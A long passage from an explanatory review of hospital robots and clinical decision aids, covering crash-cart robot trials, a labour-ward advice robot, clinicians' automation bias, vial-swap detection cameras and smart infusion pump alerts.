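The missing result is important because hospitals already have ordinary carts. A finding that speech is less demanding than blinking lights is useful for designing a robot, but it isn't a reason for a hospital to buy one.

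The effect on effort is more convincing. When researchers test six ratings, one may appear significant by chance. Multiplying the p-value by six is a simple correction for this, and the result, .036, is still below the usual threshold of .05. But the analysis again treats people in the same session as independent, and each condition had only four sessions.

Frustration was slightly higher with the robots, though not significantly so. Tanjim and colleagues suggest that participants were frustrated partly because they asked for items the cart didn't contain and the operator had no button to tell them so. One operator asked for such a button, along with a volume control and a timer. The same operator also wanted the speaker to announce "time for epinephrine" instead of just the drug's name, which would make the announcement advice on when to give the drug.

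The researchers also describe participants' attitudes to workplace robots as positive, but the ratings look more like indifference. The 23 people who answered the attitude questionnaire gave its items average ratings between 2.71 and 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The researchers have not yet shown that the cart shortens searches, which they leave to future work. Workload ratings can't show whether it does.

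### Combining the signals in a laboratory

*Help or Hindrance* (Tanjim, St. George and colleagues, 2025) tested speech and lights in combination in a laboratory study. It began with a pilot of 19 people, who found it hard to interpret sounds such as alerts as directions to a drawer or reminders about a drug. Long spoken messages were too slow, and participants were already rummaging through the drawers while the speaker was still playing "Kindly open drawer 1". The researchers shortened the message to "Drawer 1" and numbered the drawers so that nobody had to count them.

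In the main study, 84 people worked in groups of three or four, in 26 sessions. Each group carried out three five-minute resuscitations, each with a different version of the cart, in random order. One version used lights to show where items were and speech to remind the team to give drugs. Another used speech for the locations and lights for the reminders. The third gave no help. A researcher behind the cart operated it and issued the drug reminders at fixed intervals.

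Participants preferred speech for locations and lights for reminders. They rated that combination the most useful, the easiest to use and the least demanding. They also rated the reverse combination above the silent cart. The differences were statistically much clearer than in the field experiment (p = .009 or lower for every workload rating), partly because each person tried all three versions, so their ratings could be compared with each other.

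This result still doesn't show which part of the combination helped. The two versions with help used different signals for both locations and reminders, so the whole advantage might come from hearing the drawer number. That is plausible because speech also did better than lights for finding items in the field experiment. Tanjim and colleagues acknowledge that the team may miss light reminders if nobody is near the cart. The leader at the foot of the bed needs to know that a dose is due as much as the nurse at the drawers does, and speech reaches both of them, although it adds to the noise.

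The set-up probably also favoured the robot. The researchers moved items to different drawers between versions so that participants couldn't rely on memory. This made the comparison fairer, but even people who had just used the cart had to search it again. Guidance would help less on a ward where staff know their cart well, though it might help about as much where a nurse opens the cart twice a year. Of the 84 participants, 39 had a clinical background, and 33 of those had at most six months of experience, so the study provides little evidence about experienced teams.

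### What people feel when the cart is wrong

In most of these experiments the operator tried to give correct help. Batra, Pioldi and colleagues (2026), in *RFM-HRI*, had an operator make deliberate mistakes in order to build a dataset of people's reactions. They recruited 41 people, of whom 12 were nurses or doctors at a hospital and 29 were lay people in a university laboratory. Each participant asked the cart for items one at a time. The operator's script included one correct response and four failures:

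- an incomplete instruction, such as "Open the drawer" without a number
- a delay of three seconds before the answer
- directions to the wrong drawer, in both speech and lights
- a statement that the cart had not understood the request

The dataset contains 214 samples, with facial movements, head positions, transcripts and participants' own ratings. The researchers analysed 189 of these, leaving out 25 that mixed several conditions. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants' median sense of control was 4.0 after a correct response and 2.5 after a failure (p = .00165). The median was lowest, at 2.0, after the wrong-drawer failure and after the failure to understand. Participants reported confusion most often at the start of the session, and frustration became more common as the failures continued.

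Participants felt less in control, although they could still override the cart throughout the experiment by ignoring it and opening any drawer they liked. They could no longer predict whether its help would be any good. That is a problem in a resuscitation because a nurse who can't predict the cart has to check each of its suggestions.

The cart also failed far more often in the experiment than it should in real use. It was wrong in about four trials out of five, and "surprise" was the most common reaction when it did work. A cart that a hospital would buy should be right nearly every time, and the danger would then be automation bias rather than annoyance. The dataset can't be used to estimate how often people would follow a rare wrong instruction, because its labels cover the robot's errors and not the users'.

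Wrong directions were also easy to notice in the laboratory, because a person looking for a pencil knows at once that a drawer of tape is the wrong one. A nurse sent to the wrong strength of adrenaline might miss the error, because the ampoule would have the right drug name on it.

Batra and colleagues also asked how the cart should recover from a mistake. Spoken remedies made up 431 of the 674 choices after failures, and the most popular were to ask for clarification and to admit the error. The preference for spoken remedies is less certain than it looks, because the survey offered no other kind for the first 102 samples. A cart must also detect an error before it can admit it, whereas in this experiment the operator caused the error and so already knew about it.

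### Robots that take the initiative

The rule that a cart should wait for a prompt is part of a wider debate about action teams, in which specialists work together briefly under pressure. In *Taking Initiative in Human-Robot Action Teams*, Jamshad, Haripriyan, Riek and colleagues (2024) studied teams of three people and a robot that offers help without being asked. They wanted to learn how such initiative affects a team, which kinds people prefer, and how a robot could use the state of the task to decide when to act. The Cornell researchers cite this work in favour of a cart that is sometimes passive and sometimes proactive but avoids interrupting urgent tasks.

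Riek's group also found a social obstacle. In *Analysis of Social Signals in Human-Robot Action Teams*, Ramaraj, Haripriyan and colleagues (2024) observed that one person tended to take over coordination, and that team members bonded with each other but treated the robot as an outsider. If a resuscitation team did the same, it might ignore a cart's correct warning as it might a stranger's.

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether a robot should wait to be addressed. Edgar, McWilliams and Scheutz (2023) found that proactive robots improved efficiency and performance compared with reactive ones when people's mental load was high, as it is during a resuscitation. But in *When May I Help You?* (2026), where pairs of people worked with a humanoid robot in an escape room, the robot that spoke only when addressed had the higher success rate, at about 93%. The researchers present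 this difference as descriptive only, so it could be due to chance. The proactive robot produced far more interaction, which may not be an advantage in a room where several people are already talking.

The two findings are compatible if unrequested help is useful only when the robot can detect what the team needs. Edgar and colleagues built their robots around shared mental models, and a crash cart would need something similar. To remind a team about adrenaline, it needs data on when the team last gave a dose and whether the heart has started again. With that data, a reminder could prevent a missed dose, but a cart with only a clock may prompt the team to give adrenaline when the patient's heart is already beating.

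I think these experiments neither justify nor refute the strict form of the Cornell rule. No patient's treatment was at stake in any of them, and solving a puzzle late harms no one. The experiments do suggest that designers should test how much initiative a cart should take given the information it has, instead of choosing one level for the whole resuscitation.

### Showing who is in control

A cart that responds to requests also needs a way to determine whose requests count and whether a remark is a request at all. A doctor who says "adrenaline" while explaining the case to a trainee isn't ordering a dose. *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control* (Grubert, Dudley and colleagues, 2026) proposes using extended reality at the bedside, meaning headsets or similar devices that place computer images in the wearer's view of the room. The display would show who may currently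 command the robot, which of its actions that person controls, what is waiting for approval and how to override the robot.

Grubert and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds up a patient's leg while a nurse dresses a wound. Before the robot moves, the nurse would see its planned path over the patient's body and could approve, delay or change it. They argue that an approval should state exactly what it covers, such as one movement, one point of contact or a limited period. This precision would also help with a crash cart. A leader who approves "adrenaline" might want the cart to show the drawer now or to remind the team every few minutes, and a vague approval would leave the cart to determine which.

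The proposal only partly solves the problem of a six-person team in which one person holds the override. A display can show that the nurse at the drawers holds it, but the hospital or the team leader must first have given it to her. Headsets also seem impractical for people who arrive at a run and swap places every two minutes. Grubert and colleagues accept that conventional screens can show control modes too, and a small panel on the cart might be enough. They report no test with users and warn that people may come to ignore such cues or trust the system too much. They suggest experiments in which the operator changes halfway through a task, to measure how long the handover takes and whether the robot still attributes commands to the right person.

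### The person behind the cart

All the Cornell studies relied on a human operator. A researcher operated the cart in the first field trial, and two physician assistants did so in the field comparison of speech and lights. In the laboratory studies, the operator was a researcher or trained operator close to the cart. Batra and colleagues call their cart "semi-autonomous", but its operator chose the items, lights and spoken messages, while participants were told that the operator was only supervising the system. The trials therefore test the idea of an autonomous cart but provide no evidence of its reliability.

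The operator makes the cart look better at understanding the team than an autonomous cart would be. A physician assistant can hear a request over a crying relative, understand that "the tube" means a breathing tube, and see from the nurse's hands that she is still looking for it. An autonomous cart would have to do all of this with microphones, cameras and software. When it made a mistake, it would open the wrong drawer, ask a pointless question or fail to respond.

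In other respects the operator probably makes the cart look worse. The operator takes seconds to look up an item in a catalogue and press a button, whereas a computer could find the drawer almost at once. Remote driving also contributed to the sudden movements that annoyed people in the first trial. A well-engineered robot could therefore score better on usability than this cart did, and a badly engineered one might not reproduce the lower effort ratings with speech.

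Some of the work would be easy to automate. The drug reminders in the laboratory ran at fixed intervals, so a timer could issue them, and a simple database could store the contents of each drawer. Recognizing speech in a noisy room is harder, as is keeping the database correct when someone restocks the cart differently. Detecting unprompted that a clinician has taken the wrong item is harder still, because that requires working out what the patient needs.

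There appears to be no published trial of a crash cart that performs these functions by itself, and Batra and colleagues still describe autonomous detection of and recovery from failures as future work. In a modest first test, researchers could record requests during simulated emergencies, have the software choose a drawer for each one, and compare its choices with the cart's actual contents before letting it speak to a team. The test would need many requests. Even if the software answered 300 independent requests without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

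## A robot that advised nurses on a labour ward

In the Cornell trials, a person decided what the crash cart would say. Several years earlier, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Boston hospital had tried a robot whose advice came from a computer program. The robot suggested which nurse should look after which patient and which room a patient should go to, and a person accepted or refused each suggestion. *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2016) describes the system and an experiment with nurses and doctors. The journal version, which has the same title (Gombolay, Yang and colleagues, 2018), raised the number of participants from 17 to 24.

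### The resource nurse's job

A resource nurse runs the labour ward during a shift. She decides which nurse cares for each patient, and moves patients between labour rooms, operating rooms, recovery beds and the wards for women before and after birth. She also assigns technicians to operations and calls in extra staff. If the ward is too busy, she can delay or cancel a planned caesarean. She works from a whiteboard where staff write each patient's details by hand.

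The resource nurse's decisions depend on each other. A labour nurse can usually care for two patients, but only for one if that patient is pushing or in the operating room. So when a woman starts to push, her nurse's other patient needs another nurse, who may already have two patients. Nobody knows exactly when a labour will progress or who will arrive next. The resource nurse's job is manageable partly because staff nurses know their patients and do a lot without being told. A robot that waits for instructions would add to her work, so the researchers wanted to know whether a program could learn what needs doing next.

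A labour ward has too many possible plans for a computer to check them all and pick the best. Gombolay and colleagues describe a stressful 12-hour period with 20 patients, three stages of labour, 10 nurses, 20 rooms and 72 moments at which something changes. A plan needs a yes or no for each combination of nurse, patient, stage and moment, which makes 10 × 20 × 3 × 72 = 43,200 decisions. Assigning rooms adds 20 × 20 × 3 × 72 = 86,400, and deciding whether to take on each patient adds 20. These 129,620 yes-or-no decisions give 2^129,620 combinations, a number about 39,000 digits long. The paper gives a much larger figure, 2^74,649,600,000, because it multiplies the three counts in the exponent instead of adding them. Even the corrected number is too large for an exhaustive search. Good software can skip most combinations, but the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves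 every case quickly.

The other obstacle is that nobody has written down what makes one plan better than another, and a faster computer wouldn't solve that. Experts can usually list the facts they consider, but they find it harder to explain how they weigh them. The researchers therefore had the program learn from nurses' choices.

### Learning from the options a nurse passed over

Seven resource nurses used a simulation of the ward for a total of two and a half hours, which represented 60 hours of ward time, and made more than 3,000 decisions. For each decision, the program compared the nurse's choice with every alternative.

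In an invented example, a new patient needs a nurse. The program has two numbers for each nurse: how many patients of her own she has, and how many she is covering for a colleague. Anna has no patients of her own and is covering one. Beth has one of her own and Carol has two, and neither is covering any. The expert picks Anna. The program subtracts each rejected nurse's numbers from Anna's and labels each result 1, for "better". It then subtracts Anna's numbers from each rejected nurse's and labels those results 0.

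| Comparison | Difference in own patients | Difference in covered patients | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna minus Beth | −1 | +1 | 1 |
| Anna minus Carol | −2 | +1 | 1 |
| Beth minus Anna | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Carol minus Anna | +2 | −1 | 0 |

The table has no row for Beth and Carol, because the expert's choice doesn't reveal which of them she would have preferred.

The researchers used such rows to train a decision tree, a series of simple questions that ends in a prediction. In this example, the tree might learn to pick the nurse with fewer patients of her own and, if two nurses are equal, the one covering fewer. Suppose another patient arrives later, when Dana has one patient, Eve has one and covers two more, and Fay has two. The tree compares the nurses in pairs. Dana beats both others and Eve beats only Fay, so the program recommends Dana. This works with any number of nurses because the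 tree compares only two at a time. The real program also used the type of patient, the type of bed and whether the bed was occupied.

Subtraction loses some information. A choice between a nurse with no patients and a nurse with one looks the same as a choice between a nurse with one and a nurse with two, although only the second choice includes a nurse already at her usual limit.

The method can cope with some mistakes by the experts. *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling* (Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues, 2018) tested it on artificial scheduling problems. After 15 example schedules, it picked the correct action up to 95% of the time, and it still learned the expert's approach well when the expert chose wrongly in up to 20% of cases. Occasional mistakes like these tend to cancel out, but the program would learn a habit that all the experts shared. If all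 seven nurses tended to give new patients to junior colleagues, for example, it would learn to recommend that. The program learns from the nurses' decisions, and its training data don't include how the patients fared.

### Good and bad advice from a robot or a screen

Gombolay and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a mock building fire in which every participant followed a robot guide, even when it led them along unsafe routes or appeared to malfunction. Those participants were not experts in evacuation. The Boston experiment tested whether nurses and doctors would be as trusting of a robot's advice about their own work.

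The 24 participants each ran the simulated ward for four ten-minute rounds, each representing four hours. In two rounds, a small humanoid robot called Nao gave the advice aloud, with gestures. In the other two, the computer gave the advice in the same synthetic voice. The advice always appeared as text on the screen too, and participants clicked a button to accept or refuse it.

Each participant had two consecutive rounds of good advice and two of bad, without knowing which was which. Good advice was the option that won the most comparisons. For bad advice, the program reversed its ranking. Some of this advice was possible but poor, such as sending a patient who had just had an operation to triage, where staff assess new arrivals. Some was impossible, such as putting a patient in an occupied room.

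| Response | Robot | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted good advice | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 176 of 203 (86.7%) |
| Refused good advice | 20 of 208 (9.6%) | 27 of 203 (13.3%) |
| Accepted bad advice | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) |
| Refused bad advice | 178 of 204 (87.3%) | 193 of 214 (90.2%) |

Participants accepted bad advice slightly more often from the robot and refused good advice slightly more often from the screen. Neither difference was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that a robot is as safe as a screen. Even if every suggestion counts as an independent observation, the results are compatible with the robot making people accept bad advice anywhere from 3 percentage points less often to 9 points more often. The researchers also tested for equivalence, and one of the two error rates passed, but it isn't clear which because the paper swaps the names of the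 two errors in places.

Gombolay and colleagues also conclude that the robot helped people adjust when the quality of advice changed. With the screen, acceptance of bad advice was 6.7% in the second round and 17.6% in the third, among people who had just had good advice. The paper gives a one-sided p-value of 0.036 for this rise, but the usual two-sided test gives about 0.07. With the robot, the rise was smaller and not significant. A significant rise in only one condition doesn't show that the conditions differ, and a direct comparison of the two rises, using the published counts, gives a p-value of about 0.5.

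A clearer pattern appears when the counts for robot and screen are combined. People accepted about 15% of bad suggestions in their first round of bad advice (30 of 199) and about 8% in their second (17 of 219). It made almost no difference whether they started with bad advice or had two rounds of good advice first. They seem to have noticed that the adviser was poor and become more careful. On a real ward, bad suggestions would be scattered, and one might come after 50 good ones, when nobody has a reason to be suspicious.

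The bad advice was also easier to spot than many real errors would be. An experienced nurse would immediately reject a suggestion to put a patient in an occupied room. The paper doesn't separate impossible suggestions from poor but possible ones, so the refusal rate for plausible bad advice could be considerably lower than 87%.

Participants reported more trust after rounds of good advice (an average of 5.17 out of 7) than after rounds of bad advice (3.22). Their trust hardly differed between the robot (4.22) and the screen (4.16), although they found the robot more sociable and expected to enjoy using it more.

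### Three hours on the real ward

The researchers then took the robot to a working labour ward for a demonstration. In the simulation, the program had received exact data about every patient, nurse and bed, but on the ward the robot had to photograph the whiteboard and read the handwriting. Software found the grid lines, cut out each cell and matched names against a list of 15. In an earlier test, it identified about 84% of handwritten names correctly. At that rate, it would get about three names wrong on a board of 20, and a wrong name could make a busy nurse appear free. Staff therefore confirmed what the robot had read before the program used it.

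To ask for advice, a user pressed a button on a laptop and spoke a question such as "Where should I move the patient in room 1A?" The software matched the words to the closest of a set of expected questions. On the ward the adviser answered only when asked, whereas in the experiment it had interrupted people with suggestions.

Three people used the robot over three hours and asked it ten questions. Seven exchanges succeeded and three failed because of background noise. A doctor thought the robot could spread work more evenly among nurses, because some hospitals give the next patient to junior staff. A resource nurse and a labour nurse thought it could help with training. The demonstration showed that the robot's parts could work together on a real ward, with people correcting the input. The paper doesn't report whether staff followed any of the advice or whether it was good for patients.

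### What the right to refuse protects

Gombolay and colleagues place such a system between levels 4 and 6 on the ten-level scale. A robot that only speaks is at level 4, because a person has to carry out every move it suggests. This protects patients from errors that a nurse recognises. If the robot misreads the whiteboard and suggests moving a patient to an occupied room, the nurse refuses and the patient isn't moved. She can also consider things that aren't on the board, such as a colleague's exhaustion or a patient's fear of being moved. The protection would be weaker at level 6, where the machine acts unless someone objects, because a nurse busy with an emergency may not object.

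The right to refuse doesn't help when a wrong suggestion looks reasonable. If 5% of an adviser's suggestions were bad and staff accepted 12.7% of those, as they did with the robot, they would follow about 6 bad suggestions in every 1,000 the adviser made. If they accepted 80%, they would follow 40. The robot and its formal level of autonomy would be the same in both cases, but patients would be more than six times as likely to be affected by an error in the second.

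Being able to refuse advice also doesn't help when the program fails to make a suggestion that's needed. If the program has no data on a patient's bleeding, it won't suggest assigning her a nurse of her own, and a resource nurse who has come to rely on suggestions may not think of it. The experiment couldn't measure this kind of automation bias because it counted only responses to suggestions the program made.

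### When clinicians get wrong advice from a screen

More recent experiments, all using software without a robot, give a less reassuring picture of how well clinicians catch errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to correct recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

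Assessors who didn't know which group a doctor was in gave an average score of 84.9% to doctors who got correct advice and 73.3% to those who got the flawed set. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases in the flawed set had correct advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points would be about 23 points on the cases with errors. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

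The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice made doctors do worse than they would have done alone. An experiment by Kücking and colleagues suggests that wrong advice can have this effect. They asked 223 doctors and nurses to assess whether moisture had damaged the skin around wounds. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, reports that correct advice multiplied the odds of a correct decision by ten. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, which fell below the baseline according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

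According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

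On the simulated labour ward, by contrast, staff refused nearly nine out of ten bad suggestions. Differences in the tasks could explain much of this gap. A nurse can check in a second whether a room is occupied, while a radiologist who doubts a rating can only compare it with her own reading of an ambiguous image. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* says that people defer to a program more as its output becomes harder to verify. An adviser on a ward would make some errors that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. A suggestion to move the wrong one of two similar patients, for example, might be hard to catch, more like a wrong mammogram rating than a suggestion to use an occupied room.

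*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a much larger experiment, on nursing decisions. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged ten past cases in a simulated remote-monitoring task, using AI aids for recognising patients who were heading for an emergency. The aids gave different combinations of predictions and explanations. According to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, more accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while inaccurate ones made it fall sharply. In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers warn that average gains can conceal rare but severe failures. A hospital that tested an adviser on ten patients and reported only the average could easily miss one patient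 for whom the advice made the nurses' decisions worse.

Speech doesn't seem to remove over-reliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, also found a sign of it in doctors who used an AI adviser by voice while they questioned a simulated patient. This is closer to using a talking robot than a written case is, but the study didn't involve a robot.

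Evidence from real consultations is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, examined whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't (P = 0.81). The trial didn't give doctors deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show how they would have responded to it.

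### Reducing over-reliance

Twenty hours of training didn't remove the effect among the doctors in Pakistan. The training may have reduced it, but the trial didn't include untrained doctors for comparison.

A clinician who sees the reasons for a suggestion might notice a false reason, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The format of the explanation may matter. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, compared different formats for a language model's explanations to doctors. According to the summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model. Lists of possible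 diagnoses, which doctors are used to, increased the risk of following wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning gives a doctor something specific to check, but a resource nurse with several patients to place may not have time to read it.

Another approach is to tell clinicians how far to trust each answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 AI-trained doctors to test this. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah, the intervention combined a reminder of the model's general accuracy with a colour showing its confidence in each case. Such colours can direct attention to the right cases only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. A confident mistake would have a reassuring colour, which might make it harder to catch than with no colour.

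Hospitals could also require a more accurate adviser. Tajima calculates that, for an inexperienced nurse with a complex task, the AI must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10%. This threshold is not a safe guide for a ward, because the calculation uses data on reliance from members of the public who used a program to predict the outcomes of speed dates, and Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative.

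The formula also assumes that people follow wrong advice as often as right advice, because it multiplies their overall reliance on the AI by the AI's error rate. In the Boston experiment, about half of all suggestions were bad and staff accepted about half overall, so the formula would predict that about 25% of suggestions were both bad and accepted. The actual figure was 5.7%. For the mammograms, the assumption would have been much closer to the truth. A hospital therefore can't work out from an adviser's accuracy alone how many errors will reach patients. It has to test its own staff in a simulation, mixing some plausible wrong suggestions with many good ones, and count how many of the wrong ones they accept.

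## Machines that detect errors: warning against blocking

Nurses could refuse the advice of the robot on the labour ward. With a machine that detects errors, the clinician acts first and the software then checks the action. If it classifies the action as a mistake, it can record it, warn the clinician, require a reason before she continues, or block the action (a hard stop). The robot that nurses wanted, which would object on their behalf, would only have given a warning, whereas a crash cart that keeps a drawer locked after a recent dose would block the action.

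The software will sometimes be wrong, and its mistakes do more harm as it is given more power. A false entry in a log does the patient no immediate harm, and a false warning takes a few seconds of attention, but a false block can keep a patient from getting a drug he needs now.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

In 2018, almost 90% of US hospitals used smart infusion pumps. These pumps compare the dose a nurse enters with limits in a drug library, the hospital's stored list of drugs, concentrations and safe doses. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) describes how the limits work. If the dose is above a soft limit, the pump shows an alert that the nurse can override by confirming the dose. If the dose is above a hard limit, the nurse has to enter a different dose or stop using the library. The pump also shows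 an alert when the nurse changes the rate of an infusion by more than a set percentage in one step, and the nurse can override this alert too.

Suppose a drug for low blood pressure has a soft limit of 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute and a hard limit of 2 (both figures are invented). A nurse who means to enter 0.3 but types 3 hits the hard limit and has to correct the number. If she types 0.4, no alert appears, because 0.4 is a reasonable dose for some patients. The limits therefore catch wrong doses only when they are implausible. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* points out that the pump also depends on the nurse to enter the right information and connect the infusion to the right patient.

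Nurses can get around even a hard limit by running the pump in a basic mode without the library. They used this mode for about 4% of the 13.7 million infusions that Souza and colleagues analysed, and for 11% to 16% of those in a study of newborns, *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*. Nurses in the newborn study told researchers that the library lacked many of the fluids they used, so much of this was probably not an attempt to avoid the limits. But a nurse who leaves the library because one hard limit is too low for her patient loses all the other dose checks too.

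### A camera that compares vial and syringe

A clinician can also make a mistake before the drug reaches a pump, by drawing it from the wrong vial or into a syringe with the wrong label. The University of Washington's *Wearable cameras allow AI to detect medication errors* describes a system for catching these errors. Its developers published the work in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2024. A small camera on the clinician's forehead films her hands. The software picks out the vial and syringe she is holding, ignores those lying on the table, and identifies the drug from features such as the vial's shape, the colour of its cap and the size of the print. It doesn't read the words on the label, because fingers often cover them.

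Researchers filmed 418 drug draws by 13 anaesthesia providers over 55 days in 17 operating rooms at two hospitals, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Develop First AI-Enabled Wearable Camera To Detect Drug Errors*. The camera system detected 99.6% of vial swaps (its sensitivity) and raised no alarm in 98.8% of correct draws (its specificity).

The sensitivity figure is very unlikely to be based on errors that clinicians made by accident. If 1% of draws involve a swap, 418 draws would include about four, and missing one would lower the sensitivity to 75%. Staged or constructed swaps are a sensible way to test recognition, but they may be easier to recognise than the swaps tired people make between similar vials. The system also can't detect a drug that is wrong for the patient if the vial and syringe match.

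The study measured recognition but not prevention. The researchers planned to put the system into smart glasses that would warn the wearer before the injection. Nsumba, Kaitesi and colleagues have since built a camera with a buzzer and a mute button from about $100 of parts and tried it in eight surgical sessions in Uganda (*Low-cost head-mounted camera system for medication-error detection*, 2026). Clinicians found it comfortable, but the trial didn't measure how many errors it caught or how often it gave false alarms.

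### Alerts during trauma resuscitation

Detecting an error in a whole resuscitation is harder, because the software needs a record of what the team has already done. At a US trauma centre for children, team leaders can follow the standard steps on a tablet checklist. In *Designing Interactive Alerts to Improve Recognition of Critical Events in Medical Emergencies*, Mastrianni, Sarcevic and colleagues added alerts for missing vital signs, such as blood pressure and heart rate. If the leader hadn't checked off all four signs after 3.5 minutes, the missing items began to pulse. After 5 minutes, a message dropped down from the top of the screen. The researchers chose these times because, in earlier cases, half of the check-offs had come within about 3.5 minutes and three quarters within about 5.

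Leaders recorded more vital signs, and recorded them earlier, in the 95 cases after the change than in the 351 cases before it. The alerts didn't help when a leader had put the tablet down to do something else.

These alerts detect missing entries, but a missing entry doesn't always mean that nobody took the measurement. *Checklist Design Reconsidered* (Kulp, Sarcevic and colleagues, 2020) compared 98 checklist logs with video of the same resuscitations. Leaders left some completed tasks unchecked and checked off some tasks that nobody had performed. Software that relied on such a log would remind the team about tasks it had already done and fail to remind it about some it had skipped.

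Sensors and better models might fill some of the gaps. In *Exploring Runtime Decision Support for Trauma Resuscitation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) used data on patients and the team's activities to predict what the team would do in the next minute. Their best model had an average F1-score of 0.67 over 61 activities. The score combines the share of predictions that come true with the share of actual activities that the model predicts, and a perfect score is 1. If the two shares are equal, about a third of the predictions are wrong and the model misses about a third of the activities. Even a perfect forecast would only describe what the team is about to do, which may be a mistake.

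### Why an accurate detector raises so many false alarms

The camera's figures sound almost perfect, but they don't show how many of its alarms would be true. This depends on the base rate, the frequency of errors among all drug draws:

share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × error rate) ÷ [sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate)]

The University of Washington estimates that 5% to 10% of drugs are given with some kind of error, and that about a fifth of these errors involve a wrong vial or a mislabelled syringe. At the lower figure, such swaps would occur in 1% of draws (5% × 20%), or 100 in every 10,000, and the camera would detect nearly all of them. It would also raise an alarm in 1.2% of the 9,900 correct draws, or about 119 times, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

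| Swaps in 10,000 draws | Swaps detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 199 | 118 | 63% |
| 100 | 100 | 119 | 46% |
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 8% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 120 | 1% |

The bottom row uses a much lower estimate. *Drug Errors and Protocol for Prevention among Anaesthetists in Nigeria* cites one drug error in every 133 anaesthetics. If each anaesthetic involves ten draws and a fifth of the errors are swaps, there are about 1.5 swaps per 10,000 draws, and 80 false alarms for each true one. The same paper warns that staff underreport errors, so the real rate is probably higher.

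How much false alarms matter depends on whether the machine warns the clinician or blocks the drug. The camera would raise a false alarm for about every 83 correct draws. A clinician who draws up ten drugs per operation would get one roughly every eight operations, and could resolve it by checking the label. That seems a small burden, even if most of the alarms are false. If each alarm locked the syringe instead, every false alarm would withhold a correct drug, eventually from a patient in cardiac arrest.

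*Pop-Up Alerts are the Bane of My Existence* reports interviews with 11 trauma team leaders about possible alerts for a tablet checklist. Many stressed that they should be able to keep using the checklist without first dealing with an alert. One emergency doctor would accept having to dismiss an alert if at least half of the alarms were true. The camera would meet that standard only if more than about 1.2% of draws involved a swap.

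### How clinicians respond to warnings

Alarm fatigue occurs when people get so many alarms that they stop responding properly, even to the true ones. Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed data on infusion pump alarms from 90 institutions for 2014 to 2020.

| Alert | Alerts per 100 infusions | Share overridden | Alerts counted as "good catches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 2.5 | Override not possible | 289,650 |
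| Soft limit | 10.6 | 92.9% | 80,647 |
| Large change of rate | 20.3 | 97.8% | 55,601 |

Nurses overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override. The study counts an alert as a "good catch" if it led someone to reprogram the pump, and hard limits account for 68% of these. That share is not strong evidence for blocking, because it follows largely from the definition. The study counts every hard limit alert as a good catch, so blocking a dose the patient needed counts as much as blocking a tenfold overdose. The overridable alerts led nurses to change the settings about 136,000 times, or once in every 97 infusions that used the library.

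The override rate doesn't measure alarm fatigue. A nurse who raises a dose quickly because a patient's blood pressure is collapsing may trigger an alert at each step and be right to override it. Souza and colleagues had no data on individual patients, so they couldn't tell good overrides from bad ones.

Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study of drug prescribing in which clinicians overrode 75% of alerts, and 40% of those overrides were inappropriate. Clinicians therefore wrongly overrode 30% of all alerts, more than the 25% they accepted. Mastrianni and colleagues also cite a primary care study in which clinicians accepted fewer alerts as the number of alerts and repeats rose, as would be expected with alarm fatigue.

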